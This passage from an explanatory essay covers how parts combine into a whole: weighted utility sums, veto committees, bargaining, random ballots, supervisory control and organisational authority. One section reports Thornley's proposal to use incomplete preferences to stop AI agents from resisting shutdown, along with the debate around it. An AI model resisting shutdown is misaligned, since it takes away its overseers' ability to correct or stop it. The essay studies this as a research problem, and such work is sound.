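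Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and Alice gives rain tomorrow a probability of 80 percent while Bob gives it 20 percent. If it rains, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Rescaling these to add up to one gives 0.8 and 0.2. If they make the same forecasts for the next day and it rains again, the weights become about 0.94 and 0.06. If the second day is dry instead, both weights return to 0.5.

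This shift in weights resembles the way a person revises beliefs in the light of evidence, and the proof relies on the resemblance. Before anything happens, a Pareto optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of Alice's expected utility under her beliefs and Bob's under his. A single agent would maximise the same sum if it were unsure whether it lived in a world where Alice is right about the facts and it should serve her, or one where Bob is right and it should serve him. Rain is evidence for Alice's world, so the agent shifts towards serving her. When the members agree about the facts, no observation favours either of them, so the weights stay fixed and the result reduces to Harsanyi's formula.

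The cake bet also poses a problem for a whole that has beliefs of its own. The bet always gives one person 30 and the other nothing, while splitting the cake gives a total of 40. A whole with equal weights and any single opinion about the colour would therefore forbid a bet that both its members want. It has to give up either its own opinion or its respect for unanimity, and which it should give up depends on why the members disagree. Critch assumes that each knows what the other believes and has chosen not to be persuaded. If Bob has in fact seen someone test the sensors, Alice should learn from him instead of betting, and Critch suggests that she might trade some of her weight for his information. In most organisations the parts disagree because they have seen different things, so the assumption tends to fail where their local knowledge is most useful.

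Critch grants that it is a little counterintuitive for a good forecaster to gain influence over goals. For example, a sales department that predicts the market well would gain more say over what the firm is for. But members who refuse to agree to this are turning down bets that both would like. Critch adds that a person unknowingly following such a policy might experience the shift as finding the answer to a moral question.

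### Will the loser keep the bargain?

If the cake turns out red, Bob gets nothing, but he would get 20 if he could force the robot to split it. He took the bet because he thought red was unlikely, but that gives him no reason to accept the loss once the cake is red. Suppose Alice foresees that he will force a split whenever he loses, while she would keep her word. She expects 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 0 = 18 from the bet, less than the 20 she gets by splitting, so she refuses it. Members can gain the increase from 20 to 27 only if they can bind themselves to the bet's outcome. Critch's players do so by fixing the machine's policy in advance, but the departments of a firm usually keep acting for themselves afterwards.

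A long series of bets gives the loser more reason to stay. After the first rainy day, Bob's weight is 0.2. If he still gives rain only a 20 percent chance, he thinks the next day will very likely be dry, which would bring him back to 0.5, and he expects his weight to average about 0.41. He stays because he still thinks he is right. But after ten rainy days in a row, his weight is less than one in a million. Even by his own forecasts, he will need about ten more dry days than rainy ones to return to 0.5, so he might do better to leave long before then.

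Critch's condition does not determine whether anyone would join. A machine that served only Alice would be Pareto optimal, since any change that helped Bob would make her worse off. Critch therefore lists as an open problem how to ensure that each player gets at least as much as they could without an agreement.

### Units and honest reports

Even if the members will keep any bargain they make, they still have to choose how to weight each member's utility, and utility has no natural unit. If we multiply all of Bob's utilities by ten, they still describe the same preferences, but they count ten times as much in a sum. The theorem guarantees that some set of weights represents the whole's preferences, but it doesn't determine those weights if the whole hasn't formed preferences yet.

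People who combine preferences in practice choose a scale by convention. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) combines the preferences of several stakeholders into one utility function for the community. It represents each person's preferences as a list of weights on features of an outcome, rescales each list so that the squares of its weights add up to one, and averages the lists. It also mentions the option of making the weights themselves add up to one.

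How each person's weights are scaled can change the group's decision. Suppose there are two features, and one person cares only about the first while the other gives them weights of 0.6 and 0.8. If each person's weights are scaled so that their squares add up to one, the average weights are 0.8 and 0.4, so a unit of the first feature is worth two units of the second. If the weights are scaled so that they add up to one themselves, the averages are about 0.71 and 0.29, and a unit of the first feature is worth 2.5 units of the second. A committee choosing between one more unit of the first feature and 2.2 more of the second would therefore choose the 2.2 units under the first scaling and the one unit under the second, even though nobody's preferences had changed.

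The philosopher John Broome thinks we don't need a common scale beforehand, because when we judge that it is better to help one person than another, we settle whose benefit is larger. Nebel, another philosopher, disagrees and prefers some independent way of comparing people. For a firm, Broome's view has the advantage of describing what managers do, since they rarely measure anyone's utility before cutting a budget. Its disadvantage is that a department that always loses can't appeal to the scale, because the scale comes from the decisions it objects to.

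Even with a perfect scale, inaccurate reports can lead to a bad choice. Suppose two departments each score four options from 0 to 1, and the firm chooses the option with the highest total.

| | Plan A | Plan B | Compromise | No plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **First department** | 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 |
| **Second department** | 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| **Total** | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0 |

If both departments are honest, the compromise wins. But if the first department claims that the compromise is worth only 0.5 to it, the total for the compromise falls to 1.2 and Plan A wins, which the first department prefers. The second department can get Plan B by understating both alternatives, for example by scoring Plan A at 0 and the compromise at 0.4. Critch points out that members could also exaggerate how well they would do without an agreement, in order to get a larger weight, or misstate their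 beliefs. Economists have designed procedures in which members do best by being honest, but simply adding up the scores doesn't have this property.

### What a summed goal means for the parts

With honest reports, the compromise in the table is neither department's first choice. Either department would choose its own plan if left to decide, so a firm that maximises the total must overrule whichever department is in charge. This is the normal result of combining goals, because a part left to itself maximises its own term of the sum rather than the total.

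Similarly, Congress wanted to stop the office's September software purchase because it gave equal weight to the office's gain of 60 and the taxpayers' cost of 100. If it had given taxpayers half the weight, the total would have been 60 − 50 = 10, and it would have let the office buy the software. The facts and the office's goal are the same in both cases, so the weights alone determine whether Congress has a reason to override the office.

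If the weights are positive and the parts agree on the facts, a whole that maximizes the sum of their goals never chooses something that every part thinks is worse than an available alternative. This rule would protect the three employees who all opposed a pay sacrifice but whose votes on the criteria committed them to it. It does not protect a single part from being overruled by the others. *Harsanyi's simple proof of utilitarianism* notes that a sum treats one unit each for two people as equal to two units for one and none for the other, and that extending this can require extreme sacrifices. If a decision gives each of a thousand departments 0.01 and takes 9 from one other department, the total is +1, so the whole should overrule the losing department. That department loses 900 times what any other department gains, so it has much more reason to resist the decision than any other department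 has to help enforce it.

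## Letting the parts vote, veto and bargain

A department that is overruled for the sake of a thousand others would like a veto. If every part has one, the whole can never overrule any of them, but a single part that is comfortable with a bad situation can keep the whole in it.

### Two members and four pizzas

*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes a two-member committee that shares a pizza and swaps it for another only if neither member objects. One member cares only about getting pepperoni, and the other only about getting mushrooms.

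| | Plain | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **First member** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Second member** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the committee has a plain pizza, it will accept any of the others. It won't trade pepperoni for mushroom, because the first member's score would fall from 1 to 0, and it won't trade mushroom for pepperoni either. So the pizza it ends up with may depend on which offer came first.

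The committee has incomplete preferences, which means it leaves some pairs of options unranked without treating them as equally good. An indifferent agent would swap pepperoni for mushroom if someone added a penny, but the committee's first member would still object.

The committee's incomplete preferences violate the completeness axiom, but they don't make it a money pump. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A is a money pump, because it will pay a penny for each swap and end up where it started, three pennies poorer. The committee's two members accept only swaps that leave neither worse off, so no series of swaps can bring them back to the same pizza with less money.

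Wentworth also argues the converse, that a large enough committee with vetoes can reproduce any agent's preferences among finitely many options, as long as those preferences contain no circles. He regards a market as such a committee. Its traders make only deals that leave none of them worse off, and they never agree to redistribute their wealth, so the market's behaviour depends on which traders have already become rich. He guessed that human minds work similarly. One commenter doubted that a mind needs literal unanimity, and suggested that for any given decision a few parts are strong enough to block it and the rest hardly matter.

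### Trading away a veto

Wentworth later changed his mind about whether such a committee would keep its vetoes. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) consider two diners with the following utilities.

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **David** | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **John** | 2 | 3 | 1 |

John and David both like pepperoni more than mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose half the time they have mushroom and can swap it only for anchovy, and the other half they have anchovy and can swap it only for pepperoni. They have four possible plans.

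| Plan | David expects | John expects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Refuse both swaps** | 2 | 1.5 |
| **Accept only anchovy** | 3 | 1 |
| **Accept only pepperoni** | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| **Accept both swaps** | 2.5 | 2 |

If they use their vetoes, they refuse both swaps. If each gives up one veto, they accept both swaps, and each expects 0.5 more. They eat anchovy as often as before, but pepperoni replaces mushroom. Both therefore have reason to sign a contract before they know which pizza they will have.

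This depends on how often each offer comes. If they have anchovy three quarters of the time, David expects 2.5 with the vetoes and only 2.25 under the contract, so he won't sign. Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a lottery. John gives up his veto for certain, and David gives up his with probability one third. David then expects 2.75 instead of 2.5, and John expects 1.5 instead of 1.25.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that a contract like this can help whenever the whole prefers one option (here, pepperoni) to another (mushroom) but can't rank a third (anchovy) against either. If there is no such trio, the options fall into ranked groups, and a utility function can give every option in a group the same number. The four pizzas in Wentworth's first example contain no such trio, but adding a mushroom pizza that comes with a penny creates one. Members who keep signing contracts until no further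 contract would help will end up acting like a single maximizer.

The argument assumes that the members agree on how likely each offer is and will keep their promises. It also implies that if a market has no single utility function, as most economists believe of real markets, someone should be able to make money by arranging the missing contracts. Wentworth and Lorell present this as a business opportunity, but the contracts may equally be missing because they cost more to arrange than they are worth.

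### Keeping the gaps by planning ahead

The dispute matters to AI safety because *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes using incomplete preferences to stop AI agents from resisting shutdown. In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley objected that Wentworth and Lorell consider only committees that judge each swap by itself. Suppose David and John have mushroom and know that if they take anchovy, someone will offer them pepperoni for it. If they judge each swap by itself, John vetoes the anchovy and they keep mushroom.

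Thornley's alternative, the Caprice Rule, compares whole sequences of swaps. It forbids a sequence if another available one ends in something at least as good for every member and better for at least one. The diners may choose freely among the rest. The rule forbids keeping the mushroom pizza because they could get pepperoni, which both prefer. They may stop at anchovy or go on to pepperoni, so they avoid mushroom without having to rank anchovy against pepperoni.

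Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves that an agent can follow a similar rule and never carry out a plan that is strictly worse than another it could have chosen, even when chance affects the outcome. He adapts the rule from Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. He also argues that the agent's own choices won't gradually fill the gaps in its preferences if it knows what choices may lie ahead. If new options turn up unexpectedly, some gaps may close, but he proves that only a limited number can in cases without chance events.

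Wentworth replied that this merely moves the problem to the start, and the table of four plans illustrates his point. Petersen's rule excludes refusing both swaps, because accepting both is better for each diner. But each of the three remaining plans is what a single agent with some complete ranking would choose. Accepting only anchovy fits David's ranking, and accepting only pepperoni fits John's. Accepting both fits an agent that likes pepperoni best and mushroom least. Once the diners have chosen a plan, their behaviour no longer reveals a gap in their joint ranking.

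Petersen answers that whether an agent has a gap depends on what it would have been content to choose. He imagines a mule that can't compare hay with water. When it walks towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but we can't infer that it prefers hay, and it might choose the water next time. Wentworth's point is enough if we only want to predict what the committee will do next, but Petersen's matters if we want an agent that doesn't mind which of two plans it follows.

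Much depends on what the agent knows about future offers. Thornley argues that an agent that foresees these offers can plan around the loss, while one that doesn't never learns what it missed and so has no reason to change its preferences. This leaves out a designer who foresees the offers and might fill the gaps in advance when building an agent that can't foresee them. Wentworth added that an agent may plan ahead and still not know which offers will come.

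The two sides also disagree about what counts as a bad plan when chance is involved. Suppose the diners have mushroom and would have only a 25 percent chance of getting pepperoni after taking anchovy. John expects 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.5 from taking the anchovy, less than the 2 he already has, so keeping the mushroom seems reasonable. One commenter would still call keeping it dominated, because taking the anchovy leads either to pepperoni, which both diners prefer to mushroom, or to anchovy, which the pair doesn't rank below mushroom.

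Thornley replied that this standard leads in a circle. Suppose someone can't rank a career in music against one in accounting, and slightly higher or lower pay wouldn't change that. By the commenter's standard:

- music is better than a coin toss between music with lower pay and accounting with higher pay;
- that toss is better than accounting;
- accounting is better than a toss between accounting with lower pay and music with higher pay;
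- that toss is better than music.

This is a strong objection, since avoiding circles was the reason for caring about money pumps. But the commenter's standard has no obvious replacement. Francis and Gustafsson's *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* discusses two reasonable-sounding principles. One requires us to prefer a gamble that gives the same chances of better outcomes. The other allows us to choose a gamble if it is certain not to leave us with something worse. Suppose one gamble gives better-paid accounting on heads and better-paid music on tails, while another gives ordinary music on heads and ordinary accounting on tails. The first principle requires us to prefer the better-paid gamble. The second allows us to choose the ordinary one, because however the coin lands, we would be comparing careers that we can't rank.

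For a firm's departments, the most important assumption is probably that they will keep their promises. Departments that can commit to a deal gain by trading vetoes in advance. If they can't, whichever department benefits from a veto today will use it, however well the firm plans.

### Bargaining over how to decide

To solve the problem of the ten cakes, Ngo proposes that parts bargain over a procedure for making decisions instead of over each decision. Two departments that can't foresee every hire and purchase of the next ten years can still agree that one will decide on hiring and the other on equipment. Ngo calls a larger agent that works this way a coalitional agent. He wants its procedures to be incentive-compatible, meaning that each member does best by being honest and following the rules.

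Ngo's simplest example is cut-and-choose, in which Alice cuts a cake and Bob takes the piece he prefers. If Alice knows nothing about Bob's tastes, she can guarantee herself half the cake's value by cutting two pieces she values equally. Bob always gets at least half by his own measure, but Alice can get more than half by hers if she knows what he likes. Suppose half the cake is chocolate and half vanilla, she likes both equally, and Bob likes only chocolate. She can put 51 percent of the chocolate in one piece and everything else in the other. Bob takes the piece with more chocolate, and Alice gets 74.5 percent of the cake's value to her. One reader of Ngo's proposal thought that good methods of self-therapy work like cut-and-choose, since the part of the mind in charge of the session can make offers but can't force the other parts to accept them.

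Ngo suggests using a prediction market to combine the parts' beliefs. If a firm averages its departments' forecasts and gives more weight to the confident ones, each department has a reason to exaggerate its confidence. In a market, the departments trade shares that pay $1 if, say, a new product succeeds. A department that thinks the chance is 80 percent expects to gain by buying below 80 cents and to lose by buying above it. Accurate forecasters get richer and so have more effect on later prices, much as Critch's better forecaster gained influence.

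A department can still distort the market if it cares more about the firm's decision than about its winnings. Suppose the firm launches the product whenever the price passes 70 cents. The sales department wants a launch but thinks the chance of success is only 40 percent. If it can push the price past 70 cents by buying 100 shares at an average of 65 cents, it expects to lose 100 × (0.65 − 0.40) = $25. It will accept that loss if the launch is worth more than $25 to it. Other departments can profit by selling to it, but they can push the price back down only if they have enough money.

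Ngo doesn't think a market can choose actions, because a trader can profit by predicting any one piece of a complex plan, but carrying out the plan requires control over every piece. He instead suggests an auction, based on a framework that Demski helped to develop, in which parts bid for the right to carry out a plan and receive the reward it brings. A part that expects a reward of 60 has no reason to exaggerate by bidding 100. But if it knows that no other part will bid above 40, it can win with 41, and the larger agent won't learn what the plan was worth. Charging the winner the second-highest bid removes the reason to underbid, provided the bidders don't collude. The auction also can't correct a reward that leaves something out. For example, the government office would bid eagerly for its September software if the reward didn't count the taxpayers' money.

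### Drawing a ballot at random

A part can lose in a market when events prove its forecast false, but no event shows which part has the right values. Ngo therefore proposes voting on values, using a method from Newberry and Ord (2021). *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* describes a person who is unsure which moral theory is true and imagines a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's confidence in it. Someone who is 60 percent confident in one theory and 40 percent in another would give them 60 and 40 of 100 delegates. Under majority voting, the 60 delegates would win every time. Newberry and Ord favour proportional chances voting, in which an option with 40 percent of the votes has a 40 percent chance of winning, as it would if one ballot were drawn at random.

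Majority voting among three or more options can also produce circular preferences. Suppose three members rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Unlike the committee with vetoes, this group would pay to trade A for C, then C for B, then B for A, and end up with the option it started with.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty is general. He considered rules that turn any set of members' rankings of three or more options into a group ranking, and he set two conditions. If every member prefers A to B, the group must too, and the group's ranking of A and B must depend only on how the members rank those two. Only dictatorships meet both conditions, meaning rules under which the group always adopts one particular member's strict preferences. The theorem covers only rules that always give the same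 result for the same votes, so it does not apply to a random ballot, in which the group adopts the ranking of a member drawn by chance and nobody knows in advance who that will be.

A random ballot also removes the reason to lie. A member's ballot matters only if it is drawn, and the member then gets whatever it named, so it should name its favourite. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* describes the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, according to which dictatorship is the only rule without chance that is both Pareto optimal and safe from strategic lying.

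Gibbard's *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (1977) extended the analysis to rules that use chance. Every such rule under which no voter can gain by lying is a lottery over two kinds of rule. In one kind, only a single voter can affect the outcome, and in the other, only two fixed options can win. Ngo's procedures include both kinds, since he suggests choosing a part at random to decide and having the parts vote between two options. If a rule must be safe from lying and also never select an option when everyone prefers another, it must choose a dictator at random. This assumes that no voter is ever indifferent between options. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) proves that no extension of the random ballot to voters with ties keeps both properties. This limits the random ballot's use in an organisation, where most departments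 don't care about most decisions.

Honest ballots can also leave everyone worse off than a compromise would. In the earlier example of two departments, the compromise was worth 0.7 to each. If each votes for its own plan, the first expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 and the second expects 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65. Both would gain by agreeing to vote for the compromise. Ngo sees this as an advantage of random ballots, because pairs of parts that make such deals can then make deals with other pairs.

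But the deal is fragile, because the first department can gain by breaking it. If the second votes for the compromise as promised and the first secretly votes for Plan A, the first expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85. To prevent this, the departments would have to vote openly or be able to punish broken promises. Ngo also points out that once parts can bargain, they have an incentive to start from extreme positions so that others will offer them concessions to move.

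When the parts are deciding how to use something divisible, they can split it instead of drawing lots. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant examine splitting donations among charities in proportion to one's confidence in the moral theories that recommend them. Philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way, though the three write that no earlier account of moral uncertainty supported it.

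### How a threat changes a bargain

Ngo suggests that parts could choose their procedure by an idealised bargaining rule, such as the one proposed by the mathematician John Nash. Nash's rule measures each side's gain over what it would get if talks failed, then selects the agreement with the largest product of the two gains.

Suppose two departments can share $100,000 if they agree on a split, and get nothing otherwise. Each values money in proportion to the amount. If the first gets x thousand dollars, the product of their gains is

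x(100 − x),

which is largest at x = 50, so they split the money equally.

Now suppose that if talks fail, the first department can sabotage the second, which would cost the second 40 and the first 10. Failure would leave them with −10 and −40, so their gains from agreeing are x + 10 and 100 − x + 40. The product is

(x + 10)(140 − x),

which is largest at x = 65. The first department gets an extra $15,000 because of sabotage that it never carries out.

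The second department might not believe the threat, since once talks had failed, the first department would only lose another 10 by carrying out the sabotage. The threat works better if the first department has bound itself to retaliate or has a reputation for spite. This gives parts a reason to become less reasonable, which the whole doesn't want. Head office can remove that reason by reliably stopping sabotage, which returns the starting point to zero for both sides. So even a whole that governs by bargaining benefits from the power to override a part.

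### Does one part end up in charge?

A critic of Ngo's proposal argued that coalitions are unstable because their members may pick a random leader, who would then act for the whole coalition as an ordinary maximizer of expected utility. Ngo replied that choosing a leader at random is very far from Pareto optimal. In the departments' case, a random leader gives them 0.6 and 0.65, while the compromise gives each 0.7. His reply depends on a good compromise being available. Alice and Bob, who value each cake equally, expect five cakes each from a random leader, the same as from sharing.

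Ngo grants that coalitions can fall into dictatorship, as countries often do. But he thinks countries that don't become dictatorships tend to overtake those that do. Another commenter answered that democracies have been dominant only since the eighteenth century, and may lose their advantage once AI can do most human work. Neither claim is much help in understanding a mind or a firm, where the parts can't easily leave and there may be no rival to overtake the whole.

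Another critic thought that good bargaining would itself produce a single maximizer. If the members can also use lotteries, any agreement that can't be improved for one member without making another worse off maximizes some weighted sum of their utilities. With equal weights, for example, the compromise has the highest total, 1.4. On this view, Alice and Bob need a lottery only to decide which weights to use.

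Ngo agrees that a coalition and a single maximizer would behave alike if both could plan perfectly. The chess program Stockfish can ignore chess intuition because it calculates so many lines of play. Few agents can calculate that well about the real world, so Ngo thinks the rest benefit from having a part that can object to a clever plan based on experience, even if it can't find the error in the plan's reasoning. This is a good argument for listening to several parts, but it doesn't show that they need votes or vetoes, since a single decision-maker could also consult them, as one commenter pointed out. Ngo describes the theory as vague and tentative, and he hasn't proved that bargaining parts would settle on his combination of markets, auctions and votes.

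### Parts that gain power by getting attention

All these procedures assume that the relevant parts are present when the whole decides. *Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict*, a 2026 post, argues that most of a mind's preferences are dormant most of the time. Its example is Bob, who sees himself as both a vegan and a good family member. His veganism influences his daily shopping, while his wish to be a good son or brother hardly comes up until he visits home.

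The two preferences conflict when his family serves chicken for Christmas dinner. Whichever preference loses, Bob will probably feel guilty, and the guilt keeps that preference in his mind. If he eats the chicken, he may later donate to an animal charity. If he refuses it, he may make a special effort to show his family he is grateful. The post treats this as a struggle for power, in which a preference gains influence by coming to mind often. Bob could also end the conflict by deciding that his family are disappointing anyway, which would permanently weaken the preference for pleasing them.

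The post offers this as a starting point for a model and has no data. Bob's guilt might instead be a habit he learned from being scolded, with no part of him seeking power. But the example exposes a gap in the moral parliament, where a delegate's votes depend only on confidence. If a preference has to come to mind before it can affect the vote, whatever controls Bob's attention can change the result without changing his values.

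A commenter on the post described a conflict in which one side has a lasting advantage. Someone drinks too much at a party and is useless the next day. The motive to be productive then gives the person a reason to swear off drinking, and the motive to have fun offers little resistance because it is barely concerned with the future. In theory, the long-term motive should eventually win. The commenter suggested that many people keep drinking because friends and advertising constantly revive the short-term motive. That motive may also become part of how people see themselves, and it then concerns their future too.

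## Deciding when the whole can and should overrule a part

Someone who has sworn off drinking can stay away from a party, but once he is there he can't stop his friends from offering him drinks. If he knows he never refuses one, he has to stay at home, even though there is nothing wrong with going to a party. Firms and governments are often in his position. They can prevent only some of what their parts do, so they may have to step in long before anyone does any harm.

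### What the whole can forbid

Control engineers have a theory of such cases, called supervisory control. Ramadge and Wonham, in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, describe a factory or a computer network as a system that changes state whenever an event occurs. One of their examples is a machine that can be idle, working or broken down. A supervisor watches every event and can forbid some, such as the start of a job, but not others, such as a breakdown. It can't make anything happen, so it can't correct a part that does too little.

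A rule divides the possible sequences of events into permitted and forbidden ones. It is enforceable only if no unforbiddable event ever leads from a permitted sequence to a forbidden one. In symbols, let K contain every permitted sequence, including unfinished ones, and let L contain every sequence that is physically possible. Then for each sequence w and each unforbiddable event u,

if w is in K and wu is in L, then wu is in K,

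where wu is w followed by u.

Suppose a government office can be in four states: no contract, a fixed-price contract, an open-ended contract, or over budget. A supervisor can forbid the office from signing either kind of contract. Once the contractor finishes the work, the office has no contract again. Under an open-ended contract, however, the contractor's costs may rise and put the office over budget, and nobody can stop costs from rising. The supervisor therefore can't enforce the rule "sign what you like, but never go over budget". It has to forbid all open-ended contracts, even though most of them might have ended well, but it can still allow fixed-price contracts.

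The supervisor could let the office sign an open-ended contract if it could cancel the contract just before the costs rose. A whole that can intervene late can therefore give its parts more freedom early.

Ramadge and Wonham prove that every rule has a single largest enforceable part, so there is always one least restrictive way to enforce it. Suppose two sets of sequences are both enforceable, and a supervisor permits every sequence in either set. If an event that the supervisor can't forbid follows a permitted sequence, the result is still in the set that the sequence came from, so the combined set is enforceable too. Combining all the enforceable parts of a rule therefore gives the largest one. This result can fail in more realistic models, where messages arrive late or several events happen at once.

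Wonham and Ramadge, in *On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language*, show how to find the largest part of a rule that a supervisor can enforce. The supervisor removes every allowed sequence of events after which an event it can't forbid could break the rule, then checks again, because removing some sequences can make others unsafe. Suppose the first round rules out having an open-ended contract, but a minister can commit the office to one without anyone's permission. The second round then rules out having no contract as well, because the minister could sign one at any time. No allowed sequences remain, so the supervisor can't enforce any part of the rule.

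The trimming always ends if the system has finitely many states, but there may be very many states to check. Ten offices with four states each have 4¹⁰ joint states, or more than a million.

The least restrictive solution may also be unfair. Ramadge and Wonham imagine a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms, where each animal has its own one-way doors. The supervisor can shut every door except one of the cat's. It must keep the animals out of the same room and make sure that both can always get back to where they started. In the solution, either animal may leave its room first. If the cat does, the supervisor shuts the mouse in its room and lets the cat roam the rest of the maze. If the mouse does, the supervisor shuts in the cat, and the mouse may visit only the rooms from which it can get home. No other enforceable solution permits more, but this one confines whichever animal doesn't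 leave first. The theory minimises what the supervisor forbids but has no rule for how the animals share the remaining freedom.

Two supervisors can also bring a system to a halt. Suppose the finance department releases money only after the office has signed a contract, while the legal department lets the office sign only after it has the money. The office could complete a purchase under either rule alone, but it can't start one under both. To avoid this, any unfinished sequence of actions that both supervisors permit must have at least one completion that they both permit.

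### Supervising from a summary

The head of a large organisation can't follow every event in it and has to work with a summary. *Hierarchical Agent Supervision* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2018) investigates when a summary is good enough.

In their example, a courier has to take an express parcel from a warehouse to a café without being delayed. The first road leads to a junction where the courier can turn towards either of two further junctions. One has two roads to the café, one of which is open to the courier only at night. The other has a single road to the café, where bad weather or roadworks may delay the courier, and no supervisor can forbid either.

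The summary leaves out the individual roads and contains only a few routes, a delivery and an event called "delay". A high-level supervisor uses the summary to forbid one route because it leads to a place where a delay may follow. A local supervisor then works out which roads make up each permitted route. It stops the courier from turning towards the risky junction, but lets the courier choose between the last two roads to the café.

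Banihashemi and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this procedure leaves the agent exactly as much freedom as a search through the detailed model would. It also usually takes much less work, because the local supervisor never has to look past the end of the current high-level action.

The main condition is that the summary must correctly describe what a supervisor can forbid. The high-level supervisor must be able to restrict the agent to a certain set of actions if and only if the local supervisor can restrict it to ways of carrying out exactly those actions. The two levels must agree about when a supervisor can make the agent stop. Everything the agent does must also belong to some high-level action, and no complete way of carrying out one action may be the beginning of another.

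A builder's head office might break the main condition by permitting small repairs and forbidding large ones. Both kinds start with opening a wall, and what is behind it determines which kind is needed. The office can therefore prevent large repairs only by forbidding the builder to open the wall, which also prevents small ones. In the summary, small and large repairs are separate actions, so the office appears able to forbid one without the other. Banihashemi and colleagues give an abstract example with the same structure, in which two high-level actions start with the same step and an uncontrollable event determines how they continue.

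They leave open how to check that a summary meets the condition. This is a serious gap in practice, because people at the top usually rely on a summary when they don't know the details they would need to check it.

### Stopping a part halfway

Supervisory control assumes that the whole already knows which outcomes to rule out. Often the whole must also decide whether what a part is doing is still worthwhile, given that the part could be doing something else. In reinforcement learning, an option is a subroutine with its own rule for choosing actions, a set of states in which it can start, and a condition for ending. A robot might have one option for walking to the door and another for charging its battery.

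Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) examined what happens if the robot doesn't wait for an option to end. Let Q(s, o) be the total reward the robot can expect in state s if it continues with option o to the end and then follows its usual policy. Let V(s) be what it can expect if it drops the option and chooses afresh by the same policy. Their interruption theorem concerns a robot that stops an option whenever

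Q(s, o) < V(s).

The robot's expected reward is then at least as high as before from every starting point, and higher from any point where an interruption may follow.

To see why, suppose the robot interrupts just once. Nothing changes until the interruption, and from then on the robot can expect V(s) instead of the smaller Q(s, o). A single interruption therefore can't reduce its expected reward. Afterwards the robot follows its usual policy again, so the same argument applies to every later interruption.

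Sutton and colleagues tested this on a simulated journey across an open space, using seven options that each headed straight for a landmark. Going from landmark to landmark took 600 steps. A traveller who could abandon one landmark for the next cut the corners and took 474, while the best possible path took 425. Interruption achieved 72 percent of the possible saving with almost no extra computation, since the planner had already calculated the values it needed. In another test, an object had to move from position 0 to rest at position 2. One option brought it to rest at position 1, and another could take over anywhere beyond position 0.5. Interruption let the object keep moving instead of stopping halfway, which cut the trip from more than 200 steps to 121.

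The option that stopped the object halfway lost nothing when the planner interrupted it, because it had no interests of its own. A part that is an agent may lose a great deal. Suppose a pastry cook starts a cake every evening. A finished cake is worth 6 to the restaurant and 10 to the cook, who loves making them, and an unfinished one is worth nothing to either. On half of all evenings, a rush of customers arrives while the cake is half made. The restaurant would then gain 9 if the cook abandoned the cake and helped to serve. Since 9 is more than 6, the restaurant interrupts her. Its average rises from 6 to

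½ × 6 + ½ × 9 = 7.5,

as the theorem promises, while the cook's average falls from 10 to 5.

The theorem also assumes that each option keeps working in the same way until someone interrupts it, but a cook can change what she does if she expects interruptions. If she loses 6 in effort by starting a cake and gains 10 by finishing it, she gains 4 overall when she can always finish, but loses an average of 1 when the restaurant interrupts her whenever it is busy. She therefore stops making cakes. The restaurant then gets nothing on quiet evenings and 9 on busy ones, an average of 4.5, which is less than it would get by letting her finish every time.

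The whole may also be wrong about the values. In the earlier example, the office's September project was equally likely to gain Congress 60 or lose it 40, for an average of +10 if Congress left the office alone. Suppose an auditor identifies the kind of project correctly with probability p, and Congress blocks every project the auditor calls weak. Congress then gets an average of

½p × 60 − ½(1 − p) × 40 = 50p − 20.

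This is more than 10 only if p is above 0.6. An auditor who is right 55 percent of the time does better than a coin, but following her advice would reduce the average to 7.5.

### Having the right to decide without the knowledge

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to make a decision, from real authority, effective control over it. A company's shareholders have rights over its board, but the top executives may dominate the board and may in turn approve whatever the divisions propose. At each level, people with the right to refuse a proposal often accept it because they know too little to choose anything better.

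In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss and her subordinate are looking for a project. All the projects look alike at first, and some are so bad that nobody would pick one blindly. With probability E, the boss finds out what they are worth and chooses her favourite, which gives her B. With probability e, the subordinate finds out. If he knows and she doesn't, she approves his favourite, which gives her αB on average. The number α measures how well his choice suits her, and lies between 0 and 1. Her expected payoff is

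EB + (1 − E)eαB − (her cost of finding out).

The subordinate gets b from his own favourite and βb on average from hers, so his expected payoff is

Eβb + (1 − E)eb − (his cost of finding out).

A subordinate's work matters only when his superior doesn't know enough to overrule him. The more likely she is to know enough, the less reason he has to make an effort.

A simplified case shows how much this can cost her. Let B and b both be 1, let α be 0.8, and let the subordinate's cost be e²/2. He then chooses e to maximise (1 − E)e − e²/2, which gives e = 1 − E. Before her own costs, the boss gets

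E + 0.8(1 − E)².

The last column of the table gives what she would get if her supervision had no effect on his effort. (In the paper, effort becomes so expensive close to certainty that nobody reaches e = 1. The simpler cost makes the arithmetic easier.)

| Boss's chance of knowing (E) | Subordinate's effort (e) | Boss's payoff | Payoff if his effort stayed at 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
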